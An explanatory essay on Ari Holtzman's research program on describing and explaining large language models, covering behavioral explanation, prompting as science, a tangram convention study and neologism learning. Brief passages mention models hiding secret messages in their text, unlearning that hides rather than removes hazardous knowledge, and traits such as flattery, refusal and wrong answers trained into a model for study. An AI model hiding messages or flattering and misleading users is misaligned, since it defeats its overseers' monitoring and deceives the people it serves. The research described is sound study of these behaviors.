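# Ari Holtzman's research program on how language models communicate and how to describe them

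## What is the program, and in what sense are language models communicators?

Ari Holtzman is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, where he runs the Conceptualization Lab. The lab studies large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a new kind of communicator. It starts from the observation that nobody designed most of what these models do. Engineers built a procedure for predicting text, ran it at enormous scale, and then had to find out what the resulting models did. Holtzman thinks researchers still lack good concepts for describing LLMs, and the lab exists largely to look for such concepts.

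Holtzman came to this from the practical problem of getting models to write decent text. With colleagues he proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each next word at random from the smallest set of likely candidates that together cover a fixed share of the probability. The method spread widely, and OpenAI's commercial interface uses it, according to the UChicago Physical Sciences Division's *Introducing new faculty in the Physical Sciences Division 2023-24* (2023). In February 2023, while still a doctoral student at the University of Washington, he gave a talk at Chicago, *Controlling Large Language Models* (2023). It already contained much of the later program, including the idea that researchers nudge these models instead of designing them, and so must discover and name what the models turn out to do. Later that year, *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer,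 2023) turned this idea into a research agenda. He began his post at Chicago in July 2024.

The lab belongs to a wider group called Communication & Intelligence, which spans the University of Chicago and the neighboring Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. The group's seven principal investigators are Kawin Ethayarajh, Holtzman, Mina Lee, Karen Livescu, Will Merrill, Chenhao Tan and Nick Tomlin. They say they could have called themselves a natural language processing group, but they chose this name because they also study communication beyond language, and intelligence as it relates to communication.

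### How a language model works

An LLM takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from the linguist Richard Futrell (2026), the text is "Colorless green ideas", and the network gives "sleep" a probability of 0.3, "are" 0.2, "live" 0.1, and so on through the vocabulary. A chatbot generates all of its text in a loop, in which a separate rule, such as nucleus sampling, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

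Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. As Bender explains in lecture slides, training compares each prediction with the word that actually came next and, if the two differ, adjusts the weights slightly. Repeating this over a vast body of text produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

A base model continues documents rather than answering requests as such. The text it is given is called the prompt, and people get the output they want by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is that output. The OpenAI researchers who built GPT-2, an early LLM, reported in 2019 that if they put "TL;DR" after an article, the model would write a summary, because people on the internet write summaries after those letters. They could also get translations by writing a French sentence followed by a label for the English one.

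Developers make the assistants most people know by training a base model further, on examples of well-followed instructions and on human judgments of its answers. This second stage is called post-training. Holtzman and Tan (2025) point out in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that post-training on instructions has made models less sensitive to small changes in wording but also measurably less flexible. So a claim about how "language models" communicate may be true of an assistant but not of its base model.

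### The lab's five themes

The Conceptualization Lab organizes its work under five headings, the oldest of which is complex systems science. Holtzman and colleagues use "complex system" in a sense borrowed from physics, to mean a system whose large-scale patterns are hard to predict even with a good understanding of its parts. Chemists know a great deal about single water molecules, but it is still difficult to predict waves from that knowledge. Likewise, engineers can compute exactly what any one neuron in an LLM will do, but they learn little from this about what the model will write.

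Holtzman and colleagues often use copying as an example. In 2017, the designers of one summarization system added a mechanism so that it could copy names from the article it was summarizing. The designers of the Transformer, the architecture behind most current LLMs, wanted a network that would run efficiently on parallel hardware, but Transformers trained on text turned out to copy anyway.

The lab's work on predictive interpretability tries to explain an LLM through weaker models that predict aspects of its behavior. A behavior here is a rule that predicts some feature of the model's output from its input. The lab's work on machine communication covers what happens to communication as people talk more with machines and machines talk more with each other. Holtzman is also interested in its use for entertainment and would like to see video games whose main activity is talking one's way through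 a society of characters run by LLMs.

Under the heading "fundamental laws of LLMs," the lab draws a comparison to Bell's theorem. In 1964 the physicist John Bell considered all theories in which particles carry definite properties before anyone measures them and no influence travels faster than light. He proved that, if the choice of measurement is independent of the particles, any such theory limits how strongly measurements on two distant particles can agree. Experimenters later found agreement above that limit, so physicists could reject the whole family of theories at once without having looked inside a particle. The lab wants to know whether a few verified facts about LLMs could similarly determine what any such model must be doing or learning.

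As a simple example, a model can correctly reuse a name that somebody invented this morning and typed into the prompt, so it must be doing more than replaying passages from its training data. This argument falls far short of Bell's, which worked because he could state the rival theories exactly. Few accounts of what LLMs do are exact enough to refute this way. The lab presents the idea as a question, which seems right for now.

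The last heading is making LLMs reliable tools, and its vocabulary of tolerance, error handling, delegation and automation comes from engineering. An engineer can build with a component that sometimes fails if she knows how it fails and what will catch the failure. Nobody has comparable specifications for most of what LLMs do, so this practical theme depends on the descriptive themes.

### Untangling the ineffable

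The lab's motto is "Untangling the ineffable." According to *Ari Holtzman*, a biography from the university's Neubauer Collegium, Holtzman chose it because he sees creating new vocabulary as one of the main purposes of all human endeavor. His candidate terms for LLMs include "persona" and "absence blindness," which refers to models' difficulty detecting what someone has left out of a text.

The program draws on the work of William Wimsatt, a philosopher of science at Chicago, who held that human beings are limited and must work with piecewise approximations to reality. The publisher's description of his 2007 book, reproduced by the National Humanities Center's *Re-Engineering Philosophy for Limited Beings*, contrasts him with philosophers who wanted to understand the world by breaking it into the smallest possible bits. Wimsatt would have scientists do that only when they need to. Until then,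 they use rules of thumb and models they know to be false, and they aim "to recognize and metabolize" their mistakes, as he put it in an interview quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Wimsatt on… everything* (2007). This approach could appeal to someone studying a network with billions of weights. The lab describes current AI research as favoring engineering progress, theoretical guarantees or complete mechanistic explanations, and Wimsatt's view gives a reason to value partial descriptions that offer none of these.

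He also supplies a check, which is needed because "it's only an approximation" can excuse nearly anything. One of his tests of whether a thing is real is robustness, roughly whether several independent ways of getting at it agree. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists robustness among the book's main topics. A new term for LLM behavior should have to pass some test of this kind. *Carving joints into nature* (Dubova and Goldstone, 2023) reviews evidence that scientists' concepts shape the data they collect. People who have a category exaggerate how similar the things inside it are and how much they differ from things outside it, so a researcher who has the word "persona" will be apt to find personas. Holtzman showed some awareness of this danger in a 2026 talk at Stanford, *Seeing Like a Language Model*, where he warned against formalizing concepts before doing enough "stamp collecting,"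 meaning the patient gathering of observations. This helps, though researchers still decide which observations to keep.

So far "conceptualize" has meant researchers forming concepts about models, but it can also mean that models might have concepts of their own. The lab is interested in both senses, which are easy to confuse. Holtzman and Tan ask whether there are concepts that only machines use, and how one might convey them to people. A possible case appeared in 2022, when two researchers proposed that the image generator DALL·E 2 had a "hidden vocabulary" of nonsense words that reliably produced pictures of particular kinds of thing. Others disputed this. Holtzman and colleagues observe that the dispute is hard to settle, because showing that one nonsense word lacks its supposed meaning does not show that there is no vocabulary. Another approach is to give the model a word and ask about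 it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers taught a model new words tied to ways of responding, then asked it to describe its coming answer in a way that would produce the same behavior if used as an instruction. The description can at least be tested by using it as one.

M. Beatrice Fazi goes much further, arguing that LLMs synthesize coherent, self-enclosed "worlds" of their own. Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* rejects this, using Donald Davidson's argument that we could have no grounds for crediting anyone with a conceptual scheme wholly closed to our own, because recognizing something as language already involves starting to interpret it. If Davidson is right, the idea of a machine concept that nobody could ever explain to a person is doubtful. His argument still allows for machine concepts that people lack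 now but could learn, which is all Holtzman and Tan need. The first sense of the word requires even less, since "persona" could be a good term for predicting what a model will write even if the model has no concept of a persona.

### What "communicator" commits one to

Holtzman and Tan suggest that if we discovered an intelligent alien species, we would learn things by playing simple card games with the aliens that we would have trouble learning by dissecting them. They argue that language is the natural place to study an LLM because it is the channel for which training has optimized the model. Accepting this argument means accepting that a model's replies vary in regular ways with what one writes to it, and that exchanges with it are worth investigating as exchanges. It does not require a view on whether the model means what it writes.

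The group has been careful about saying that language models communicate. When Holtzman and Tan organized a symposium at Chicago in October 2024, the announcement from Communication & Intelligence (2024) referred to technology that "attempts (simulates?) communication with humans," and it listed what counts as communication among the questions to discuss. Communication & Intelligence's *The Beginning of Machine Communication* makes a claim more about researchers than about machines, that having a model that can use language, however imperfectly, is changing how people think about machine learning models in general. Holtzman also uses "communicate" for a process that presumably involves no intentions. He wants to work out how LLMs "communicate with themselves" in the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of a Transformer reads and adds to.

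On an older and more demanding view, communication requires intention. The philosopher Paul Grice held that hearers work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is trying to be informative, brief and relevant. Critics including Bender argue that LLMs have no such communicative intent. If they are right, any sense a reader finds in the output is supplied by the reader. The information systems scholar Kalle Lyytinen comes close to saying this in *Interview with Kalle Lyytinen* (2026), where the output makes sense "if we decide it makes sense." For the sociologist Elena Esposito, by contrast, looking at LLMs in terms of communication makes it unnecessary to treat them as advanced intelligences at all.

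The thin sense is defensible, but it also covers a vending machine, which responds in regular ways to what one puts into it. Unlike vending machines, people in conversation adapt to each other by settling on shared names for things and then using those names. Researchers can measure whether LLMs do this.

### A test with tangrams

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, measured it. None of the four researchers belongs to Holtzman's lab, and they did not set out to test its program. They used a classic psychology task in which two partners see the same grid of tangrams, ambiguous figures built from simple geometric shapes. One partner, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out. Both then learn whether the choice was right. Each pair played 50 rounds, swapping roles every round. Each of the ten figures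 came up once in every block of ten rounds. Human pairs typically begin with long descriptions and end with short ones, such as "the ice skater."

In the first experiment, 109 people from a university subject pool played with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5, without being told which. GPT-5 also played with a copy of itself. The researchers tracked accuracy, description length, and the overlap in wording between a pair's successive descriptions of the same figure (the number of distinct words that appear in both descriptions, divided by the number of distinct words across the two).

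| Pair | Accuracy, early to late | Words per description, early to late | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout; about twice the human pairs' level by the end |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 by the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The machine pairs formed conventions and made almost no errors by the fourth block, but their descriptions stayed very long. GPT-5 has little reason to shorten them, because long descriptions carry no penalty for it and it can look back at every word of the earlier rounds. It also described the figures differently from people. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model sort the descriptions, and 68% of those from human pairs were analogies, against 5% of those from machine pairs, which mostly listed shapes or mixed shapes with analogies.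 The pairs of a person and GPT-5 improved a little but still did poorly, and people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. Directors generally reused more of an earlier description if it had worked than if it had not, except when GPT-5 was describing figures to a person.

To test whether this was only a matter of style, the researchers ran a second experiment with 142 people, using a "Humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Descriptions in mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, about half were now analogies, and GPT-5 began to reuse wording that had worked. Accuracy rose only slightly (p = 0.04) and remained far below that of human pairs. Overlap in wording did not rise significantly and also stayed below the human level. Yet 59% of the people who played with the re-prompted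 model took it for a person, compared with 12% for the model with its default prompt and 84% for actual people.

Jones and colleagues conclude that forming conventions is a property of a pair, and that partners need some shared way of interpreting what they see before they can build on each other's descriptions. This fits the lab's decision to treat communication among machines as a subject of its own. The machine result deserves some caution because both partners were GPT-5 with the same prompt, so they were likely to misperceive a figure in the same way. The low starting accuracy shows that the two copies still had something to work out, but not that GPT-5 would do as well with another company's model. A different team, which used pictures of baskets and had one partner direct throughout, found that accuracy between machines fell over the rounds.

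The researchers acknowledge that their experiment does not settle the question of intention. Some theorists hold that forming conventions requires reasoning about what one's partner knows. If they are right, GPT-5 has some of that ability. If it has none, conventions can form without such reasoning, and the theorists are also wrong that people need it.

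## What counts as explaining a model's behavior?

The 2023 paper that set out the program also closes Holtzman's doctoral dissertation, *Interpretation Errors* (2023). The rest of the dissertation is about cases where models don't do what their users want. Holtzman concluded that the models were mostly doing what people had trained them to do, and that the people had often misunderstood what that was.

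### The Newformer

The paper opens with a thought experiment in which an industry lab releases a model called the Newformer, which beats every Transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks (standard tests with a scoring rule), including brand-new ones. Its design is completely different and doesn't use attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier tokens. Everyone knows what kind of data it was trained on, but training cost so much that nobody, including the lab, can afford to repeat it. Smaller versions don't have the same abilities. How much of what researchers know about language models would still apply?

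If a new architecture replaced Transformers, anyone who understood them through their attention patterns would have to start over. Something similar happened when Transformers replaced recurrent neural networks, which carry a running memory from word to word. Researchers had learned to visualize the gates that control this memory, but Transformers have no such gates. Holtzman and colleagues point out that researchers switched to Transformers before anyone had a theory explaining how recurrent models worked.

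Questions about input and output would still apply to the Newformer, such as whether it repeats phrases more often than its training text does, how many worked examples it needs in the prompt before it performs a task well, and whether it tends to copy its input when someone asks for a paraphrase. Belinkov and Bisk showed in 2017 that spelling errors make translation systems less accurate, and anyone could run that test on the Newformer the day it appeared. Holtzman and colleagues want a large inventory of such tests.

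Categories like "copying" may go out of date too. Holtzman and his coauthors reply that as long as people train models to mimic things people understand, the models will show patterns that people can perceive. This is a reason to expect some patterns, but not necessarily the ones already on the list. The old tests would still be worth running, since we would learn something about a model by finding that it doesn't copy.

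### Why scores are not enough

Holtzman and colleagues use "emergent behaviors" to mean patterns in a complex system that are hard to predict. Other researchers in the field usually define emergence by what happens as models, datasets or computing budgets grow. Under Holtzman's definition, a behavior could stop being emergent once someone learned to predict it. This doesn't weaken the argument, which is about where to start while nobody can predict the behavior.

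Benchmarks are a poor place to start because they measure how well a model performs, not how it does so. Performance data about a bicycle would not let anyone reconstruct its gears. The SNLI benchmark, for example, gives a model two sentences and asks how the second relates to the first, but researchers found that systems could often answer correctly from the second sentence alone. A benchmark also covers only what somebody thought to test. Scores could not have revealed that GPT-2 would summarize a text followed by "TL;DR"; people had to read what it wrote.

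Holtzman and colleagues still consider benchmarks the best way for labs to compare models. Once someone has noticed a behavior, researchers can also use it to create new tests. For example, if a model can hide a secret message in its text, they can ask it to do so in a limerick and then in a computer program.

Holtzman and colleagues think that even if every company released all its models tomorrow, it would still be hard to explain how ChatGPT writes a short story, because nobody can explain how *anything* writes a short story. They suggest comparing a model's training data with its output. Some patterns appear in both, such as summaries after "TL;DR." Others appear only in the output, such as the empty translations that many large models produce, or only in the training data, as long-range consistency in stories did in 2023. Patterns in the data that cause a different pattern in the output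 are the hardest to find. Such a pattern may explain DALL·E 2's nonsense words.

### From copying to induction heads

Copying is their main example of how research should go. Anyone who read summaries generated by Transformers could see it, and Al-Rfou and colleagues reported it in a Transformer language model in 2019. Elhage and colleagues then looked for the parts responsible and found that some attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to draw on, specialize in copying.

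This work led to the discovery of induction heads. If an article mentions "Zelda Quimby" and "Zelda" comes up again later, an induction head finds what followed the earlier "Zelda" and makes "Quimby" more probable. Olsson and colleagues showed in 2022 that induction heads also match looser patterns. These heads appear to be responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

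Holtzman and colleagues contrast this with research that began with the numbers inside models. Several teams found that the vectors large language models use to represent words are anisotropic, meaning they crowd into a few directions. The teams treated this as a defect and tried to correct it. Later work suggested that anisotropy may not limit the models and may even help them.

The authors picked these two cases to make a point, and the copying case is less one-sided than it first looks. Researchers knew what to look for inside the network because they already knew about copying, but they learned about the looser kind of pattern matching, which is itself a behavior, by studying the heads.

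### Measuring an explanation in bits

Holtzman and colleagues also define behavior mathematically. They treat a model as a function M: X × R → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of possible outputs, and R is a source of randomness, included because the same prompt can get different replies. A behavior is a function B: X → F, where F is the set of features B can predict. For an image generator, B might give the probability that the picture contains a dog. For a language model, it might predict whether the model will get stuck repeating itself.

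A behavior explains the model to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the output. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. The reduction is called mutual information:

I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

Here H(M) is the uncertainty about the model's output, and H(M | B) is the uncertainty that remains when B's prediction is known. Both depend on the distribution of inputs. If every possible string is equally likely, nearly all inputs are gibberish, and a good behavior has to predict what the model does with gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues call this uniform distribution the "mechanistic distribution" because it comes close to the goal of reverse engineering the whole model. Researchers who care about the prompts people actually write can use those instead.

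A rule that filled a library would be a poor explanation however well it predicted. So Holtzman and colleagues borrow the principle of minimum description length, a formal relative of Occam's razor, and look for the behavior that minimizes

|C(B)| + αH(M | B)

where |C(B)| is the number of bits it takes to write the rule down in some code C, and α sets how heavily the remaining uncertainty counts.

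Suppose a model answers every question with "yes," "yeah," "no" or "nope," all equally often. The uncertainty is 2 bits per answer. A rule that correctly predicts from the question whether the answer will be positive or negative leaves two equally likely words, so the uncertainty falls to 1 bit. If the rule takes 10 bits to state, the total is 10 + α with the rule and 2α without it, where α can be thought of as the number of answers one wants to predict. The rule therefore lowers the total only when α exceeds 10.

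If a model ignores its randomness, as a language model does when it always picks the most probable token, a perfect copy of it predicts every output exactly. No behavior could have higher mutual information, but nobody has learned anything from the copy. Holtzman and colleagues call this case degenerate. Their formula penalizes the copy because describing it requires writing out all the model's weights, but a large enough α outweighs any fixed penalty. They therefore also want behaviors to point to regularities that help researchers form new hypotheses, though this requirement is not part of the formula. Holtzman and Tan later made the same point about faithfulness, arguing that the only truly faithful explanation of an output is the entire computation behind it, which is useless as an explanation.

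The formula has other gaps. It counts all bits equally, so predicting whether an answer is true can score at most one bit, and predicting whether it opens with "Sure" or "Certainly" might score just as much. Holtzman and colleagues say they want to predict the aspects of text that people care about, such as factuality. The formula also gives no credit for a prediction that never changes. If a model repeats itself in 5% of its outputs whatever the prompt, a rule stating this leaves H(M | B) equal to H(M), because the calculation starts from the model's overall distribution of outputs as if researchers already knew it. But Holtzman and colleagues wanted to ask, among other things, how often the Newformer repeats itself.

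One can also reasonably doubt that short rules exist. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that people probably can't distill a model with terabytes of weights into a paragraph, since this might mean that a vastly simpler model could do the same job. That is a good reason not to expect a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker reason to doubt short explanations of one behavior, which covers only some aspects of the output. The rule about "yes" and "no" was useful even though it left half the uncertainty in place.

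### Prediction as explanation

A metamodel is a model that predicts what another model will do. In the Conceptualization Lab's predictive interpretability, the metamodel must be weaker than the LLM, which rules out a perfect copy of the LLM. A weaker metamodel may still be hard to understand, since it could be a small neural network as opaque as the large one.

An old objection to treating prediction as explanation is that a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Holtzman and colleagues want behaviors that transfer, so that a rule found in one context predicts where the model will be useful or fail in another. But a barometer's predictions also transfer well. The barometer doesn't explain the storm because it doesn't cause the weather, and moving its needle won't prevent rain. A behavior in Holtzman's sense predicts the output from the input, which does help cause the output.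 Researchers can change the part of the prompt that a rule relies on and see whether the output changes as the rule predicts. A metamodel that passes many such tests explains something, even if it doesn't explain the model's internal mechanisms.

### Formalizing too early

Holtzman and colleagues published the 2023 paper in the *Journal of Social Computing* in June 2025. They kept its formulas unchanged, as well as its complaint that researchers had paid too little attention to formalizing what models do. Less than a year later, in the abstract of his Stanford talk, Holtzman called for more stamp collecting.

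The two positions are mostly compatible. The formulas define what it would take for any rule to explain a model, but they don't specify which concepts to use. For example, they can't show whether "persona" is a good concept or how to define it. The authors play down the formulas, calling the problem "more fundamental than a missing formalism," and don't calculate the objective for any actual model. The Stanford abstract still favors predictive interpretability.

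The mathematics supports the warning, because the length of a rule depends on the words available for stating it. "It flatters anyone who shows it a poem" is a short rule only for people who have the word "flatter". Without that word, they would have to list the compliments. The formula takes this vocabulary, the code C, as given, but the lab is still trying to find it. Anyone who applied the formula too soon would favor patterns that today's words describe briefly, and would probably discard an oddity like DALL·E 2's nonsense words, which take a long list to state and help predict few pictures.

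It is harder to say how much collecting is enough. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024) surveys more than 250 studies on English-language models before task-specific training alone. Holtzman and Tan compare prompting to plant breeding, in which people developed systematic methods for getting the traits they wanted long before they understood genes. They expect such work to produce formal concepts eventually, as when loose observations about examples in prompts became the defined method of in-context learning.

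The two positions conflict in one place. In 2023, Holtzman and colleagues argued that without a formal account of models' outputs, researchers studying the internals would find it much harder to distinguish what needs explaining from noise. Their own best example suggests otherwise, since researchers started with an informal idea of copying and still found induction heads. The later, more patient view fits that history better.

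### Training a new word into a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose training new vocabulary into the model as another way to get it. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar word can mislead. For example, researchers named a single unit in a network the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version of sentiment its own word, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one.

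They also think that successful words settle at a useful level of detail, and that behavioral testing alone is too coarse for specifying people's goals or predicting what a model will do. This is a fair criticism of a list of test scores, but it applies less to the model behaviors Holtzman describes, because they are also meant to have a level of detail between test scores and individual neurons.

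With Oyvind Tafjord, they tried the method on seven traits in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They froze all the weights of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and added a new word to its vocabulary. They trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. For each trait, they used 2,100 training examples, each containing a question, a request for the new kind of answer, and an answer that had the trait. The examples didn't explain what the word meant.

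The researchers then asked Gemma twelve questions about the word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into an instruction. They also asked Gemma for synonyms. They replaced the new word with the instruction or a synonym and measured the effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behavior and 100% is the strength of the trait in the training examples.

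| Trait | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except lengthening answers, and the descriptions did nearly as well on average. But Gemini may account for some of the descriptions' success. The researchers suspect that for "like," Gemini partly picked up on how often Gemma used the word in its replies, rather than on what Gemma wrote about the trait. The same could have happened with flattery if Gemma's replies were themselves flattering. So the 83% reflects everything a second model could infer from Gemma's replies, which may be more than Gemma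 can report about the new words.

The synonyms are weaker evidence. Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and many of the synonyms seem to reflect that word. The embedding for short answers started from "accurate," and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact," "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for wrong answers started from "single," and its synonyms included "small" and "tiny."

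The most striking synonym was "lack," which Gemma listed in an informal early experiment when asked for synonyms of a new word trained on one-sentence answers. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a plain-language account of the work, says the researchers first took this for a failure. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer," its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been exposed to the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, although only the word is strange, since people also have the concept of brevity. Both models come from Google, so the same effect in an unrelated company's model would be more impressive.

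A better candidate for a machine concept is a trait the researchers called "likely." An answer has this trait if Gemini gives it a higher probability than a reference answer, which people can't easily tell from reading the text. When the prompt used a new word for the trait, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. A word can evidently convey a distinction that people would struggle to put into a prompt.

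Others have since taken up the method. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that with the same data and settings, new words steered a model better than LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model through a small set of added weights. When asked about a new word, their model occasionally made up other new words. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) teaches a model a word for a worrying trait, uses that word as the whole system prompt during later fine-tuning, and removes it before deployment. The word's training includes questions about the trait, so an accurate description from the model would be less surprising.

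*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out when a model can describe such a word correctly. The method also requires someone to choose a trait and collect examples of it first. Hewitt and colleagues can name a pattern and test what the name does, but noticing the pattern still requires reading a great deal of what models write.

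## Why experiment with prompts instead of opening the model?

Researchers often discover what a model does by trying new prompts on it, but many of their colleagues look down on this as alchemy. Holtzman and Tan wrote *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* to defend it. They think the critics confuse prompt engineering with prompt science. Prompt engineering means searching for the prompt that works best for one model, task and dataset, often by brute force and without trying to explain why it works. Prompt science means varying a model's input to discover or confirm regularities in the text it writes and the probabilities it assigns.

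Prompt science has to make claims that could turn out false. Someone who tries five hundred prompts and keeps the best one has a useful prompt but hasn't claimed anything about the model. An example of a testable claim is that adding "let's think step by step" makes answers to math problems more accurate, which anyone can check on new problems.

Holtzman and Tan divide the work into exploratory prompting, or trying new prompts to see what happens, and prompting studies, which vary prompts in a structured way to test a hypothesis. They hope to find behaviors that nobody would have expected from earlier models but that are predictable once found.

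### The shift cipher

In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues explored an early version of GPT-4 by prompting it and reported that it could write a small 3D game from scratch and hide messages in the first letters of a story's lines. McCoy and colleagues then ran prompting studies and found that some of the model's abilities were narrower than they looked.

One of these abilities involved shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and start again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw." The model could decode messages but had trouble encoding them, even though anyone who can decode "fdw" by counting back three places also knows how to encode "cat." It also did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others.

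A person working by hand would find a shift of 12 no harder than a shift of 13, so the model was probably not just applying the rule. It seems to have depended on examples in its training data. Decoding may also have been easier because the answer is ordinary English, which a text predictor is good at producing. A shift of 13 can test this. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward or backward leads to the same letter, and encoding and decoding are the same operation. If a model still decodes better than it encodes, the rule can't be the reason.

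None of these experiments required the model's weights, but they don't show what the network computes when it gets a shift of 13 right.

### How much credit prompting deserves

Holtzman and Tan write that nearly every major capability attributed to LLMs was first unlocked by prompting. One example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 2022, Wei and colleagues put worked solutions in the prompt and got higher math scores. Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect just by adding "let's think step by step." People tend to reason in writing after phrases like this, and models had picked up the pattern from their training text.

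Developers later trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to reason this way, and these models did better on hard mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Researchers found the technique through prompting, but much of its later improvement came from training.

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the two more closely. Developers prompt a model to criticize and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles. They then train the original model on the revised answers. The finished model no longer needs the prompts because training has changed its weights.

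Holtzman and Tan go too far when they describe ChatGPT's training on human feedback as essentially automating effective prompting strategies. People's judgments of a model's answers contain information about what they prefer that wasn't in any prompt. The history strongly supports crediting prompting with the discoveries, but offers less support for crediting it with the capabilities themselves.

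### Marr's levels and the case for looking inside

Many researchers prefer to study a model through mechanistic interpretability, which explains it by the workings of its internal parts. Holtzman and Tan compare this approach with prompting experiments using three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed in 1982 for systems that process information. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers how it physically carries them out. For example, a cash register adds up prices because the shop needs a total. It might do this by adding digits from right to left and carrying, using either gears or a chip.

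Prompting works best at the computational level. The cipher experiments showed what the model could do and suggested which training data was responsible. Mechanistic interpretability works best at the implementation level, and both approaches can help explain the algorithmic level between them.

The modular addition circuit shows what mechanistic interpretability can do at its best. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda and colleagues trained small Transformers on it and fully reverse engineered the algorithm they had learned, which treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 sits at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. A network can do this with the sines and cosines of the angles, using identities such as

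cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Right answers alone would not have revealed this method. Zhong and colleagues later found that networks can learn to solve the same task with different strategies, which they called the clock and the pizza. Researchers have since looked for such methods in medium-sized language models.

There are also practical reasons to look inside. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining individual neurons helped show how. Test questions may not reveal the difference, because a model may fail them in either case. Prompting also can't reveal a behavior until someone writes a prompt that triggers it. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse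 engineering might help researchers anticipate safety problems in models not yet built (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

Holtzman and Tan accept that prompting experiments and mechanistic work complement each other, but they argue that mechanistic work is hard to scale up and needs precise hypotheses about a model's internals. They say it has mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. Sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split a model's activity into nameable features, were supposed to uncover concepts nobody had suspected, but Holtzman and Tan cite several studies that found the method unreliable.

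In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. People who study prompts can also read a pattern into a few replies, but they can easily check it with new prompts or on another model.

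Prompting can fail to reveal what a model is able to do. Gemma could already produce "likely" answers, but it was hard to find an input that brought them out, and a newly trained word did this better than examples. This seems to conflict with Holtzman and Tan's claim that when people find it hard to describe a task precisely in a prompt, this is a powerful signal that the model lacks an accurate representation of the concepts involved.

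### Brittleness, prompt hacking and generalization

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's output drastically. Critics count this against prompting, but Holtzman and Tan argue that although it makes prompt engineering harder, it makes prompt science more powerful, because it helps researchers find out what influences a model. When a prompt gives little context, the model has to guess from small clues who is writing and what kind of text should follow. Holtzman and Tan imagine training data in which math problems with a correctly placed comma are answered correctly 80% of the time, and those with a misplaced comma 40% of the time. A text predictor would have good reason to use the comma as a clue, even though people would ignore it.

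This is a good reply when researchers can trace a change in the output to something like the comma. If rewording a prompt changes the results with no visible pattern, they learn mainly not to trust a result from a single wording.

Another complaint is that researchers can try prompts until they get the result they want. Kosch and Feger call this prompt hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report a favorable one. Holtzman and Tan reply that an LLM doesn't answer questions by itself. The complete system also includes a prompt and a method for choosing tokens, so if a better prompt gets better results, that is a real capability of the system. They say the real problem is that researchers optimize prompts too little.

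The argument works for capabilities, since a model that reliably solves a problem with one prompt can solve it, but not for claims about what a model tends to do. A researcher who tries a hundred prompts and reports the one that made a model rude hasn't shown that the model tends to be rude. Even for capabilities, the researcher should choose the prompt using one set of problems and report the score on another.

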